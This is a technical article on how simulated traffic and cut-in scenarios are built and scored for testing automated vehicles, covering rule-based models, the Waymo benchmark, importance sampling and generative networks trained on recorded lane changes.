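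Correlations between traits are harder to add. Liang drew the settings independently, but a driver who accepts short gaps may also tend to move over quickly. If the same 10% of drivers had both habits, independent draws would combine them in only 1% of simulated drivers, and a test would contain far fewer of the most abrupt cut-ins. Estimating such correlations takes many lane changes by the same people, which motorway recordings don't provide. Even average settings are hard to fit. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) reports that lane changes were too rare in highD to estimate MOBIL's parameters reliably, and uses standard values from the literature instead.

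Fixed settings also can't make a driver's behavior vary over time. SUMO's older car-following model adds random noise to the speed, which Erdmann and Wagner (2025) describe as driver imperfection. But the model draws a new random number at each step, so inattention at one step doesn't make inattention at the next more likely, as it would for a person who is distracted for five seconds.

The basic MOBIL rule also leaves out hesitation. A MOBIL driver changes lanes as soon as both conditions hold, whereas a person may drift towards the marking, look again and pull back. The tested vehicle then has to decide whether to brake for a car that may never enter its lane. Rules can cover some of this. PTV Group's *How the Automatic Lane Change (ALC) Decision Model works* includes rules for aborting a lane change that has begun, and SUMO's code has a function that can re-check a change just before the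 car moves. Someone still has to specify when and how often drivers change their minds, and a simulated driver can't turn back partway if the car jumps instantly to the next lane.

### Scoring a simulator against recorded traffic

Liang used the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public benchmark that began in 2023, to compare SUMO with simulators that learn from recordings. As Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, an entrant receives a map and about one second of recorded traffic, then simulates the next eight seconds 32 times for up to 128 road users. The score measures how probable the real eight seconds would be if the simulator were correct.

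The original version used nine measures:

- Motion: speed, acceleration, and the turning equivalents of both.
- Interaction: distance to the nearest object, collisions and time-to-collision.
- Road: distance to the road edge and whether the vehicle leaves the road.

For each road user and measure, the scoring program sorts the simulated values into a histogram. At each time step, it finds the share of simulated values in the same bin as the real value. It then takes the geometric mean of these shares over time, and finally a weighted average over all measures and scenes.

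If the share is 0.5 at one step and 0.02 at another, the ordinary average is 0.26, but the geometric mean is √(0.5 × 0.02) = 0.1. A simulator's score therefore drops sharply when a real driver does something the simulator almost never produces. Montali and colleagues showed the effect with one prediction network, which scored 0.425 when it repeated its most likely future 32 times and 0.472 when it sampled varied futures.

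A perfect score of 1 is unattainable. Because the program pools values over time, even 32 copies of the real recording scored only 0.765 in 2023. *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) uses a later version of the score and reports 0.833 for such copies and 0.399 for vehicles that hold their speed and direction.

### SUMO against learned simulators

Liang wrote a program to convert Waymo's maps into SUMO road networks and fill in missing traffic-light states. Each vehicle then received its random settings and a route, and the sublane model handled lane changes. SUMO can't represent driveways or car parks, so extra rules held parked cars still and moved some off-network vehicles at a constant speed. Liang scored the eight-second runs with the 2024 version of the benchmark and also ran SUMO and two learned simulators for 60 seconds.

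| Simulator | Score, 8 s | Collision rate, 60 s | Off-road rate, 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART (learned) | 0.751 | 0.35% | 2.06% |
| TrafficBots v1.5 (learned) | 0.699 | 25.07% | 15.26% |
| SUMO (rules) | 0.653 | 0.47% | 0.73% |

SMART cuts movement into half-second pieces and predicts the next piece, much as a language model predicts the next word. This version has 8 million parameters, while SUMO has fewer than 100 that a user can tune. Liang notes that SUMO reaches 87% of SMART's score with about 0.001% of the parameters. The 87% makes SUMO look better than it is, because traffic that ignores everything around it already scores about 0.40. The real recording scores 0.83, and SUMO covers roughly 59% of the range between those two scores, while SMART covers roughly 81%. The parameter count also leaves out the knowledge that programmers wrote into SUMO's code.

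The closest of SUMO's 32 simulated futures was on average 5.8 metres from the real paths, compared with 1.5 metres for SMART. Waymo's data contain no planned routes, so Liang's program had to guess them, and some of the difference comes from this rather than from how SUMO's cars drive. The benchmark also doesn't isolate lane changes. None of its measures records which gap a driver accepted, and many lane changes take nearly as long as the eight-second run.

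The 60-second runs only partly support the claim that rule-based models are more stable. TrafficBots performed badly, but SMART had slightly fewer collisions than SUMO, though it left the road almost three times as often. Liang also shows a SMART run in which, after about 50 seconds, cars turning left failed to give way and hit oncoming traffic. Low collision and off-road rates alone don't make traffic human-like. As Montali and colleagues point out, a simulator can avoid every collision by keeping all its vehicles still.

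### The current leaders, and what the score misses

According to Waymo's *Sim Agents*, the 2025 version of the benchmark adds a measure for running red lights. There was no formal competition in 2026, but the leaderboards remain open, according to Waymo's *Challenges*. The highest result that Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026) report in *RLFTSim* is their own, 0.7867. They further trained a small version of SMART with a reward based on the benchmark score itself. TrajTok, another learned simulator, follows at 0.7861.

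These differences are tiny. Lu and colleagues give TrajTok a score of 0.7852, which differs from the other published figure for TrajTok by more than the gap between first and second place. Ahmadi and colleagues also rescored some older entries, assuming they never ran a red light, which raised their scores by 0.016 to 0.018. A similar gain would put SUMO at about 0.67, still well behind.

A higher score does not always mean better driving. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a version of SMART scored highest, at 0.755, but collided more and completed fewer tasks than cars trained mainly by driving among copies of themselves, which scored 0.725. In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse explains how this can happen. Collisions and road departures now carry half the weight in the score, and labelling errors create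 false ones in the recordings. When Cornelisse removed every collision and road departure from the real recordings, they scored only 0.72, which would have placed them 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard.

SUMO probably loses some points in the same way, because its cars seldom collide or leave the road. But it also scores lower than SMART, at 0.33 to 0.44, on the motion measures, which don't count collisions, so its cars do speed up, slow down and turn less like the recorded ones than SMART's do. Ahmadi and colleagues warn that the cluster of scores at the top may reflect the limits of the measure.

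### When rules are still useful

The strongest argument for rules is that engineers can trace what happened. If a MOBIL driver cuts in and the tested vehicle brakes too late, they can recompute both conditions, see which gain led to the lane change and repeat the run with a different politeness factor. The settings of a learned simulator can be less predictable. Lu and colleagues built one with adjustable preferences for safety, staying on the road, speed and acceleration. In an early version, the speed setting was supposed to make cars drive more gently, but it brought 76% of them to a standstill. The team found this only because they checked the cars' motion as well as their response to the setting, and then corrected it.

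Rules also need no training data and work on any road the simulator can represent. They may be all a tester needs to check that software handles ordinary traffic, or to repeat a cut-in with only one setting changed.

Rule-based driver models are less suited to estimating how often an automated vehicle will fail. Montali and colleagues describe rule-based drivers such as those using the IDM as "overly accommodating", which makes the traffic too easy. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) cites a study by Hagedorn and colleagues that tested many driving programs on the nuPlan benchmark with learned traffic instead of IDM traffic. The programs' scores fell by different amounts, and their ranking changed. Part of the fall may come from nuPlan's scoring, which penalises some safe departures from the recorded human drive.

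Learned simulators are getting better at long runs. Xiao, Feng and Yan (2026), in *Long-term Traffic Simulation via Structured Autoregressive Modeling*, built one that also generates the vehicles that enter during a run. *Apollo World* (2026) combines learned drivers with runtime checks that reject implausible responses. A simple planner then looks for a valid replacement.

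## Lane changes drawn from fitted statistics

Another way to build test traffic is to record many real cut-ins, describe each by a few numbers, fit probability distributions to those numbers and draw new cut-ins from the distributions. These can include the short gaps that people sometimes accept but MOBIL drivers refuse, which are the most likely to expose a fault. Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016) did this with recordings from Michigan in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*. Their method, accelerated evaluation, draws dangerous cut-ins far more often than people make them, then corrects the crash rate to account for this.

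### Three numbers for each cut-in

The recordings come from the Safety Pilot Model Deployment, a programme that had logged 34.9 million miles of everyday driving around Ann Arbor by April 2015. Ninety-eight of its cars carried equipment that measured the distance to other vehicles and the position of the lane markings. When another vehicle moved into the lane ahead of one of these cars, Zhao and colleagues noted its speed, the gap and the TTC at the moment its centre line crossed the marking. They found 403,581 lane changes in which both vehicles were travelling at 2 to 40 m/s and the gap was under 75 metres. The model covers only the 173,692 of these in which the gap was closing, so it leaves out drivers who pull in close ahead at a higher speed and then brake.

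A cut-in described in this way is a parameterised scenario. *Generating Edge Cases for Testing Autonomous Vehicles Using Real-World Data* distinguishes a logical scenario, which gives a range and distribution for each parameter, from a concrete scenario, which gives each parameter a value. Zhao and colleagues produce a concrete cut-in in four steps:

1. Draw the speed of the car cutting in from the recorded speeds.
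2. Draw x = 1/gap from a Pareto distribution, f(x) = (1/σ)(1 + k(x − θ)/σ)^(−1 − 1/k).
3. Draw y = 1/TTC from an exponential distribution, f(y) = (1/λ)e^(−y/λ), whose mean λ is smaller at higher speeds.
4. Calculate the tested vehicle's speed, which is the other car's speed plus gap/TTC.

If the draws are 25 m/s for the lane-changing vehicle's speed, 30 metres for the gap and 6 seconds for the TTC, the tested vehicle is travelling at 25 + 30/6 = 30 m/s. The team used the reciprocals of gap and TTC so that short gaps and TTCs fall in the upper tail of each distribution.

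The choice of curve matters most in that tail. Pareto and exponential curves both fitted the TTC data, with scores 0.23% apart, and Zhao and colleagues chose the exponential because it is simpler. But most recorded lane changes are harmless, so a good overall fit is weak evidence that a curve fits the few dangerous ones. Suppose the mean of 1/TTC is 0.1 per second, an invented value. Under the exponential curve, about one cut-in in 22,000 has a TTC below 1 second. Under a Pareto curve that starts at zero, with the same mean and a shape parameter k of 0.2, about one cut-in in 525 does.

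### Importance sampling

The simplest way to estimate a crash rate is to draw cut-ins from the fitted distributions, simulate each one and divide the number of crashes by the number of runs. If the true probability of a crash is γ, an estimate within a fraction β of it takes

n = (z/β)² × (1 − γ)/γ

runs, where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For a crash probability of 1 in 100,000 and an error of at most 20%, (z/β)² is 96 and n is about 9.6 million. Nearly all of those runs end without a crash.

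Importance sampling draws the cut-ins from a different distribution, g, in which dangerous ones are common. Let f(x) be the original probability density of a cut-in x, and let I(x) be 1 if the cut-in ends in a crash and 0 if it does not. Multiplying and dividing by g(x) leaves the crash probability unchanged:

γ = ∫ I(x) f(x) dx = ∫ I(x) [f(x)/g(x)] g(x) dx

The second integral is an average over cut-ins drawn from g, in which each crash has weight w(x) = f(x)/g(x) instead of 1. If g produces a certain cut-in 1,000 times as often as f does, a crash in that cut-in has weight 1/1,000. The estimate is the sum of the crashes' weights divided by the number of runs. It is correct on average as long as g can produce every cut-in that might end in a crash.

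For example, g might raise the mean of 1/TTC in the invented exponential distribution from 0.1 to 0.5 per second. A TTC below 1 second would occur in about one draw in 7 instead of one in 22,000. The weight is 5e^(−8/TTC), so a crash after a cut-in with a TTC of 1 second counts as 0.0017 of a crash.

With weights, the number of runs needed becomes

n = (z/β)² × (E[I w²]/γ² − 1)

where E is the average over draws from g. In an idealised case, 10% of the runs end in a crash and every crash has the same weight. That weight has to be 1 in 10,000, because 10% of it must equal 1 in 100,000. E[I w²] is then 0.1 × 0.0001² = 10⁻⁹, γ² is 10⁻¹⁰, and n is 96 × (10 − 1), or about 860. The estimate is as accurate as one from 9.6 million plain runs.

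In practice, the weights vary, which increases the number of runs needed. If some kind of crash is less likely under g than under f, a single crash of that kind can have a very large weight, and the estimate may appear to have converged before one occurs.

The ideal g would produce only cut-ins that end in a crash, in their natural proportions. Every weight would then equal γ and one run would be enough, but nobody can construct this distribution without already knowing γ. Zhao and colleagues approximated it with the cross-entropy method. They simulated a batch of 500 lane changes, shifted the distributions towards the lane changes that ended in a crash, and repeated this with a new batch.

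### The tested vehicle and the speed-up

The tested vehicle was a simulated car with automatic emergency braking and adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set time headway. Zhao and colleagues modelled the emergency braking on a 2011 Volvo V60, but warn that the model is only approximate. The simulated car starts emergency braking when the TTC falls below a threshold that depends on speed, and its deceleration builds up to 10 m/s².

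The team estimated the rates of conflicts, crashes and injuries. A conflict occurs when the tested vehicle is alongside the other car or less than about 9 metres behind it, a zone taken from Lee and colleagues' study of commuters. A crash occurs when the gap falls to zero. A formula converts the closing speed at impact into the probability of a moderate, severe or fatal injury. The table shows the distance needed to estimate each rate to within 20%, at 80% confidence.

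| Event | Ordinary driving | Accelerated simulation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 45,300 miles | 16.4 miles | 2,770 |
| Crash | 47.1 million miles | 4,020 miles | 11,700 |
| Injury | 47.0 million miles | 2,530 miles | 18,600 |

Importance sampling accounts for only part of these ratios. To estimate the conflict rate, the team needed 364 simulated lane changes with importance sampling and about 5,900 without it, or 16 times as many. The remaining factor of about 170 comes from leaving out the driving between lane changes, as any simulation of single cut-ins does. Importance sampling generally reduces the number of simulations more when the event is rarer. Plain simulation converged to the same conflict rate, so the weights worked as intended.

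### A failure rate per real lane change

The main advantage of this method is that it can estimate how often crashes would occur in real traffic. The Michigan cars met one closing cut-in every 7.64 miles, so a crash rate per cut-in can be converted into a rate per mile. Applying the formula for plain sampling to the 47.1 million miles in the table gives roughly one crash per 150,000 closing cut-ins, or one every 1.1 million miles. Many later generators can't provide such a figure, because they produce dangerous cut-ins without estimating how often people make them.

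The conversion assumes that the tested vehicle meets as many cut-ins as the human drivers in Michigan did, but its own driving affects this number. More drivers may pull in if it leaves a long gap ahead, or pull in without seeing it if it stays in their blind spot. Zhao and colleagues start each simulation when the cut-in is already under way, so they can't measure these effects.

Later researchers addressed this by simulating continuous traffic. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* extends importance sampling from single scenarios to a whole driving environment. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a two-part safety test for independent assessors to run, and one part uses this approach. The background vehicles react to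 the tested vehicle and behave dangerously more often than real drivers do, and weighting the results recovers the natural crash rate. The other part uses predefined scenarios, including routine ones. Liu and colleagues cite a finding that over 90% of automated vehicles' crashes involved neither unusual road conditions nor dangerous behaviour beforehand, so a test made up only of extreme cut-ins would miss many crashes.

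### What three numbers leave out

Speed, gap and TTC at one moment don't determine the path a car takes. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* measures how much the path matters, using 362 cut-ins from highD. None of them came close to a collision, so the researchers simulated each one with ten starting headways, from 2.0 seconds down to 0.2, and used four models of a careful driver in place of the tested vehicle. They then replaced the recorded path with simplified versions and checked whether the same runs failed. When the cutting-in car jumped instantly into the new lane, many runs failed that had passed with the recorded path, because the driver model had less time to react.

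Zhao and colleagues' simulations begin when the car cutting in is already crossing the marking, so they may overstate the crash rate of a vehicle that watches for sideways movement. But the car then holds its speed, which leaves out drivers who pull in and brake. In the highD comparison, adding the car's average acceleration to the description brought the results closer to those with the recorded path. More detail also helped in *Parameterisation of lane-change scenarios from real-world data*, where describing the car's motion at four points instead of two reduced the error in its forward position from 5.0 to 0.8 metres in one recorded cut-in and from 5.7 to 3.9 metres in another.

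Drawing parameters independently can also create impossible combinations. Zhao and colleagues found that, at a given speed, the gap had little effect on the TTC, so they drew the two separately. Suppose a car at 30 m/s gets a gap of 70 metres and a TTC of 2 seconds. Each value is possible, but together they require the tested vehicle to travel at 65 m/s, or 234 km/h. Zhao and colleagues limit each distribution to plausible values, but this doesn't prevent such combinations unless the program also checks the resulting speed.

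The remedy is to model the parameters jointly. *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020) uses the joint distribution of gap and closing speed in 414,770 cut-ins from the same Michigan programme. A joint distribution is harder to estimate when there are more parameters. One tool is a copula, a function that describes how the parameters vary together, so that each parameter's own distribution can be fitted separately. Reichenbächer, Rank and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the Joint Probability of Scenario Parameters with Gaussian Mixture Copula Models*, compared such models on nearly 18 million events from Mercedes-Benz customers' cars. A copula that allows several clusters of typical parameter combinations did better than a simple one. However, the events involve a vehicle braking ahead rather than cutting in, and the data include only situations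 that the cars' assistance systems classified as critical.

Zhao and colleagues' data also pool all drivers, because the instrumented cars recorded unidentified drivers pulling in ahead of them. The model therefore can't show whether a minority of drivers causes most of the crashes.

### Learning the parameters from whole trajectories

In *Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric for Scenario-Based Assessment*, de Gelder, Hof and colleagues (2022) derived the parameters from recorded trajectories instead of choosing them in advance. Their data came from 20 people who drove the same car along a set route, for 63 hours in total, and encountered 289 cut-ins. The team described each cut-in by the other car's speed and sideways position at 50 moments, plus the duration, the tested vehicle's initial speed and the initial distance between the vehicles. These 103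 numbers are too many to estimate a reliable joint distribution from 289 examples.

A technique called singular value decomposition finds the patterns that account for most of the variation. It approximates each cut-in as

cut-in ≈ average + c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + c₃u₃

where each u is a fixed pattern of 103 numbers and the three coefficients c differ from one cut-in to the next. Three patterns explained 84.5% of the variance and four explained 94.1%. To generate a new cut-in, the program picks a recorded one at random, adds a little noise to its coefficients and converts them back into a trajectory. This procedure, kernel density estimation, preserves relationships between the coefficients without assuming a particular shape for their distribution.

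The team scored the generated cut-ins by their Wasserstein distance from cut-ins held back from training. This distance measures how far one collection must shift to match another, so lower scores are better. They added a penalty if the generated cut-ins were closer to the training data than to the held-back data. The learned parameters scored 1.30, and five parameters chosen in advance scored 1.70. Treating the learned coefficients as independent gave 1.28, so assuming independence did not worsen the score. But the score covers all cut-ins, and a good score doesn't guarantee that the rare dangerous cut-ins are right.

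Three coefficients did best under this scoring. In the later highD comparison, which was based on whether simulated runs passed or failed, four or five generally worked best. The method depends heavily on its recordings. De Gelder and colleagues warn that if the recordings contain no reckless cut-ins, the program is unlikely to generate any, even with importance sampling. The trajectories also run in open loop.

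### Matching simulated traffic to recorded traffic

In *Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2021), Yan, Feng and colleagues built background vehicles that respond to the tested vehicle. They based the vehicles' behaviour on about 8,200 hours of motorway-speed driving in Michigan, in daylight and on dry roads. Every tenth of a second, each simulated vehicle chooses one of 31 accelerations or a lane change to the left or right. It chooses each action with the same probability as recorded drivers did in a similar situation.

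Small errors in these probabilities build up. If simulated drivers accelerate slightly too often, for example, traffic gradually becomes too fast. Yan and colleagues therefore treated a vehicle's speed as a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the present one. They calculated the distribution of speeds that the chain settles into, then found the smallest change to the acceleration probabilities that made this distribution match the recordings. They adjusted car-following in a similar way and left the lane-change probabilities alone.

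The table gives the Hellinger distance between simulated and recorded distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The team also fitted SUMO's car-following models to the Michigan data.

| Simulated traffic | Speed | Gap to the vehicle ahead |
|---|---|---|
| SUMO with the IDM | 0.755 | 0.659 |
| SUMO with the Wiedemann 99 model | 0.629 | 0.691 |
| Recorded probabilities, before adjustment | 0.786 | 0.237 |
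| Recorded probabilities, after adjustment | 0.147 | 0.197 |

The improvement in speed was expected because the adjustment targeted speed. Lane changes were also about as frequent as in real traffic, at one every 4.86 kilometres compared with a published figure of one every 4.45 kilometres.

Yan and colleagues then tested a vehicle controlled by the IDM and MOBIL in 5 million runs of 400 metres. It crashed 276 times in their traffic, or about once every 4,500 miles, and never in SUMO's. Kalra and Paddock's figure for American drivers is one reported crash every 526,000 miles. The tested software may be poor, and many of the crashes might be too minor for anyone to report. But the simulated traffic may also be too dangerous, because every lane change takes just one second, so the crash rate could be unrealistic even though the speeds and gaps are realistic.

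All the background drivers also share one behaviour model, which Yan and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Part of their data covers 108 people for six weeks each, so it could support some comparison between drivers.

### Adding realistic sideways movement

People drift within their lane even when they don't intend to leave it. Software that detects cut-ins early has to distinguish this drift from the start of a lane change, so a test is too easy if the simulated cars drive perfectly straight until they change lanes. *A Two-Level Stochastic Model for the Lateral Movement of Vehicles* (Neis and Beyerer, 2024) simulates the drift in two layers. A Markov model generates the broad movement from side to side, and a noise model adds the fine movements. The program runs 10,000 times faster than real time.

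Neis, Ziehn and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Lane Change Modeling for Automated Driving Function Validation*, extended the model to motorway lane changes, so that a single model generates a car's sideways movement before, during and after the change. A test still needs another source for gaps and speeds. Such models can preserve differences between drivers. *Efficiently Modeling Lateral Vehicle Movement* presents a two-level model that reproduced the behaviour of five drivers from separate recordings of each, though a sample of five can't show how much drivers vary in general.

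### From recordings to critical motorway scenarios

*From Real-World Traffic Data to Relevant Critical Scenarios* (Lüttner, Neis and colleagues, December 2025) combined recording, selection and simulation in one process. The team filmed a German motorway from an ultralight aircraft for about five hours and found 1,615 lane changes. Three people driving an instrumented car made another 857. Because the camera's angle could shift a vehicle's apparent position by about a metre, they detected lane changes from peaks in sideways speed, which a constant shift doesn't affect.

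Cars took 6.73 seconds on average to change lanes in the aerial recordings and 6.87 seconds in the data from the instrumented car. Lorries took 6.36 seconds, although they were slower than cars in highD. The definition of duration probably explains part of this difference, because it covers a narrower section of the peak for wider vehicles.

The team then looked for critical lane changes, for example those with a time headway below 0.9 seconds. By this standard, 68.5% of moves to the left were critical, compared with 22.2% of moves to the right. Lüttner and colleagues suggest that drivers speed up and close in on the vehicle ahead when they pull out to overtake. The figures therefore don't measure how much room these drivers left for a tested vehicle behind them. The duration of a lane change did not correlate with any measure of criticality.

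To create new scenarios, the team picked one recorded lane change by hand and loaded it into Vissim. They put a car-following model in control of one vehicle and reduced its preferred time gap in five steps, producing progressively closer encounters. They also simulated a system that makes an automated car increase its gap to the vehicle ahead when someone is about to overtake very closely. In one run, the overtaking car came within 0.2 seconds of the automated car, which had already gained enough room in front to avoid braking during the manoeuvre. Such variants can reveal a fault, but they lack the probabilities that Zhao and colleagues' method needs to turn failures into a crash rate.

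## Autoencoders and adversarial networks trained on recorded cut-ins

De Gelder and colleagues described each recorded cut-in with a few coefficients, each scaling a fixed pattern of motion. A neural network can learn a more flexible compression and generate new paths from it. Researchers have tried this with variational autoencoders (VAEs), which learn to compress and rebuild recordings, and generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce paths that a second network cannot distinguish from recorded ones.

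The Aachen group behind highD used both GANs and variational autoencoders (VAEs) in *Data-Driven Maneuver Modeling using Generative Adversarial Networks and Variational Autoencoder* (Krajewski, Moers and colleagues, 2018). In 2019 the group followed with BézierVAE. *Multi-Agent Scenario Generation in Roundabouts with a Transformer-enhanced Conditional Variational Autoencoder* (2025) explains that this model has an extra layer that keeps position and speed smooth using Bézier curves, which are defined by a few control points. In *A Deep Learning Framework for Generation and Analysis of Driving Scenario Trajectories*, Demetriou, Alfsvåg and colleagues (2020) combined an autoencoder with a GAN to handle lane changes of unequal length. Mammen, Kayatas and Bestle (2025) trained a VAE and three kinds of GAN on the same cut-ins in *Evaluation of Different Generative Models*, so the models' results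 can be compared directly.

### How a variational autoencoder works

In the 2025 comparison, each cut-in is a table of 100 moments. Each row gives the time, the car's sideways distance from the centre of the lane it is entering, and its speed, which makes 300 numbers in total. Training repeats four steps:

1. The encoder, a neural network, takes the 300 numbers and outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each of ten latent variables.
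2. For each latent variable, the program draws a random number ε from a standard normal distribution and calculates z = μ + σε.
3. The decoder, a second network, turns the ten values of z into 300 numbers, a rebuilt cut-in.
4. The program adjusts both networks to lower the loss.

The loss adds two terms:

loss = ‖rebuilt cut-in − recorded cut-in‖² + β × D

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's output is from a simple reference distribution. If the reference is a standard normal distribution, each latent variable contributes

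½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

The divergence term is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, and 0.82 when μ = 1 and σ = 0.5. Without it, the encoder could give every cut-in its own precise point, far from the others. A random z would usually fall between those points, where the decoder has not been trained. If β is too large, every cut-in gets the same distribution and z carries no information. The 2025 comparison used a β of 0.001, which puts most of the weight on rebuilding cut-ins accurately.

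The textbook way to generate a new cut-in is to draw z from the standard normal distribution and decode it. Kayatas, Bestle and colleagues (2023), in *Generation of Realistic Cut-In Maneuvers to Support Safety Assessment*, found that their encoder's outputs did not all follow that distribution, so they fitted a curve to each output and drew μ and σ from the fitted curves. But they fitted each curve separately, so the draws ignore any relationship between the latent variables. Like Zhao and colleagues' independent draws of gap and TTC, they could combine values that never occur together.

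The 2023 model's sideways positions had nearly the same distribution as the recorded ones in three separate one-second periods. The team also searched the generated cut-ins for the nearest match to one recorded cut-in. That match was closer to the recording than the best fit of the team's earlier 20-parameter formula, though a single example is weak evidence.

### Why autoencoders smooth and average

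The ten numbers in z cannot hold every detail of the 300 that describe a cut-in. Where z does not determine a detail, the decoder minimises its squared error by producing the average of all the cut-ins that could have led to that z. The random ε increases this averaging because it makes similar cut-ins share values of z.

Suppose two cars each move 3.5 metres sideways in three seconds, one starting a second after the other, and z does not distinguish them. If both follow the fifth-degree polynomial described earlier, each reaches a sideways speed of 2.2 m/s. Their average is gentler, taking four seconds and peaking at 1.7 m/s. Such averaging softens abrupt lane changes the most, and these give the tested vehicle the least warning.

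Demetriou and colleagues saw this smoothing when they compared recorded cut-ins with their autoencoder's versions. Most of the cut-ins it rebuilt worst came from a minority in which the car was slowing relative to the recording vehicle, so the gap was closing. These are the cut-ins that have a TTC and matter most in a test. However, some of the largest errors came from sudden jumps in the recorded distance, which may be sensor faults. Smoothing removes these jumps too, and a simulator needs reasonably smooth paths.

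### The GAN game and mode collapse

A GAN has no encoder. Its generator G turns random numbers z into a cut-in. Its discriminator D takes a cut-in and outputs the probability that it is a recording. Training alternates between the two networks, each of which has its own loss:

- Discriminator: −E[ln D(x)] − E[ln(1 − D(G(z)))]
- Generator: −E[ln D(G(z))]

Here x is a recorded cut-in and E is an average. If the discriminator outputs 0.9 for recorded cut-ins and 0.1 for generated ones, its loss is 0.21 and the generator's is 2.30. Training then adjusts the generator to raise the discriminator's output for generated cut-ins. If generated cut-ins become indistinguishable from recorded ones, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 for every cut-in, so its loss is 1.39 and the generator's is 0.69.

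These losses don't compare a generated path with one particular recording, so averaging doesn't help the generator. They also don't require every recording to have a generated counterpart, so a generator can do well by producing a few convincing patterns and leaving out the rest, a failure called mode collapse.

Rare drivers are the easiest for the generator to leave out. Suppose 2% of recorded drivers cut in abruptly, and the generator reproduces everyone else perfectly but never produces an abrupt cut-in. The best possible discriminator could use this omission to lower its loss by only 1%, from 1.386 to 1.372. If half of all drivers were missing, it could lower its loss by 31%. Training also uses small batches. With 32 recordings per batch, as in the 2025 comparison, 52% of batches would contain no abrupt driver. The generator gets feedback only on the cut-ins it produces, so once it has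 stopped producing abrupt ones, nothing directly pushes it to start again.

A Wasserstein GAN (WGAN) replaces the discriminator with a critic C, which gives each cut-in a score instead of a probability. The critic's loss is

−E[C(x)] + E[C(G(z))] + λ E[(‖∇C(x̂)‖ − 1)²]

The last term keeps the critic's slope close to 1 at points x̂ between recorded and generated cut-ins. The difference between the critic's average scores for the two sets then approximates the Wasserstein distance, which de Gelder and colleagues used to score their cut-ins. The critic's score still has a usable slope when a discriminator's output would be so close to 0 or 1 that the generator could learn very little from it. Leaving out drivers also increases the distance more if their cut-ins are very different from everyone else's.

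Other GANs, such as TimeGAN and SeqGAN, are designed for sequences. The 2025 comparison includes TimeGAN, and other researchers have used SeqGAN to generate dangerous lane changes.

### Lane changes of unequal length

Most neural networks of this kind need inputs of a fixed size, but some lane changes take three seconds and others ten. Kayatas and colleagues resample every recording, up to 20 seconds long, to 100 evenly spaced points and keep the time of each point as one of the three inputs. The points are 0.06 seconds apart in a six-second recording and 0.2 seconds apart in a 20-second one. The network also generates the times, so each new cut-in has its own duration. However, a three-second lane change in a 20-second recording gets only 15 points.

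Demetriou and colleagues kept the original spacing between points, so their 3-to-7-second cut-ins, recorded by Volvo, ranged from 30 to 70 points. Short sequences are usually padded to full length with a dummy value. But any pair of coordinates is a possible position on the road, so no value can be recognized as a dummy. Repeating the last position instead would leave the shortest sequences more than half padding, and a program would then have to estimate where each generated lane change ends.

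The team therefore trained two kinds of recurrent network, which process a sequence one step at a time, on batches of equal-length cut-ins. In the first, an autoencoder compresses each cut-in to a fixed number of values, and a GAN learns to generate new sets of values. A small additional network estimates from these how many steps the decoder should run. In the second, RC-GAN, the user chooses the length, and the program supplies it to the generator and discriminator at every step. RC-GAN produced complete cut-ins at the requested lengths instead of truncating longer ones.

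To score the models, the team matched each generated cut-in to the nearest recorded one. The matching distance is the average distance within these pairs, and coverage is the share of recorded cut-ins that were nearest to at least one generated cut-in. A third measure pairs each generated cut-in with a different recorded one so that the total distance is as small as possible. The team also compared recordings with other recordings, which shows what a good score looks like.

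| Compared with recorded cut-ins | Matching distance | Coverage | One-to-one distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other recorded cut-ins | 43.3 | 88% | 75 |
| RC-GAN | 30.4 | 66% | 430 |
| Autoencoder with WGAN | 44.7 | 56% | 230 |
| Autoencoder with basic GAN (3–5 s only) | 53.3 | 42% | 359 |

RC-GAN scores better than real data on matching distance alone because it stays close to a limited set of recordings. With one-to-one pairing, the best model's distance was 79, against 36 for real data, even without the worst quarter of the pairs. All three models therefore left out part of the recorded variety, although RC-GAN and the autoencoder models produced some cut-ins with a closing gap.

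### Four models compared

*Evaluation of Different Generative Models* uses more than 8,000 cut-ins recorded by the sensors of a fleet of test cars on German motorways. Most of the cars cutting in were travelling at 20 to 35 m/s and started 3 to 4 metres from the centre of the test car's lane. To imitate a shortage of data, Mammen, Kayatas and Bestle trained each model on about 2,000 randomly chosen cut-ins. Each model then generated as many cut-ins as the full set contained, and the team compared the generated cut-ins with the full set.

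They used two measures based on the straight-line distance between lists of 100 values, and lower is better for both. MiVo adds the average distance from each generated cut-in to the nearest recorded one and the variance of the distances from each recorded cut-in to the nearest generated one. In the paper's example, three generated cut-ins are 4, 2 and 3 away from their nearest recorded ones, and three recorded cut-ins are 3, 2 and 3 away from their nearest generated ones, so MiVo is 3 + 1/3 = 3.33. The Hungarian distance pairs generated and recorded cut-ins one to one, as Demetriou and colleagues did.

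| Model | Training time | Generation time | MiVo | Hungarian distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 10 min | 11.5 ms | 0.155 | 0.246 |
| Basic GAN | 2 h 48 min | 4.6 ms | 0.253 | 0.326 |
| WGAN | 2 h 55 min | 4.5 ms | 0.254 | 0.298 |
| TimeGAN | 19 h 45 min | 129 ms | 0.265 | 0.344 |

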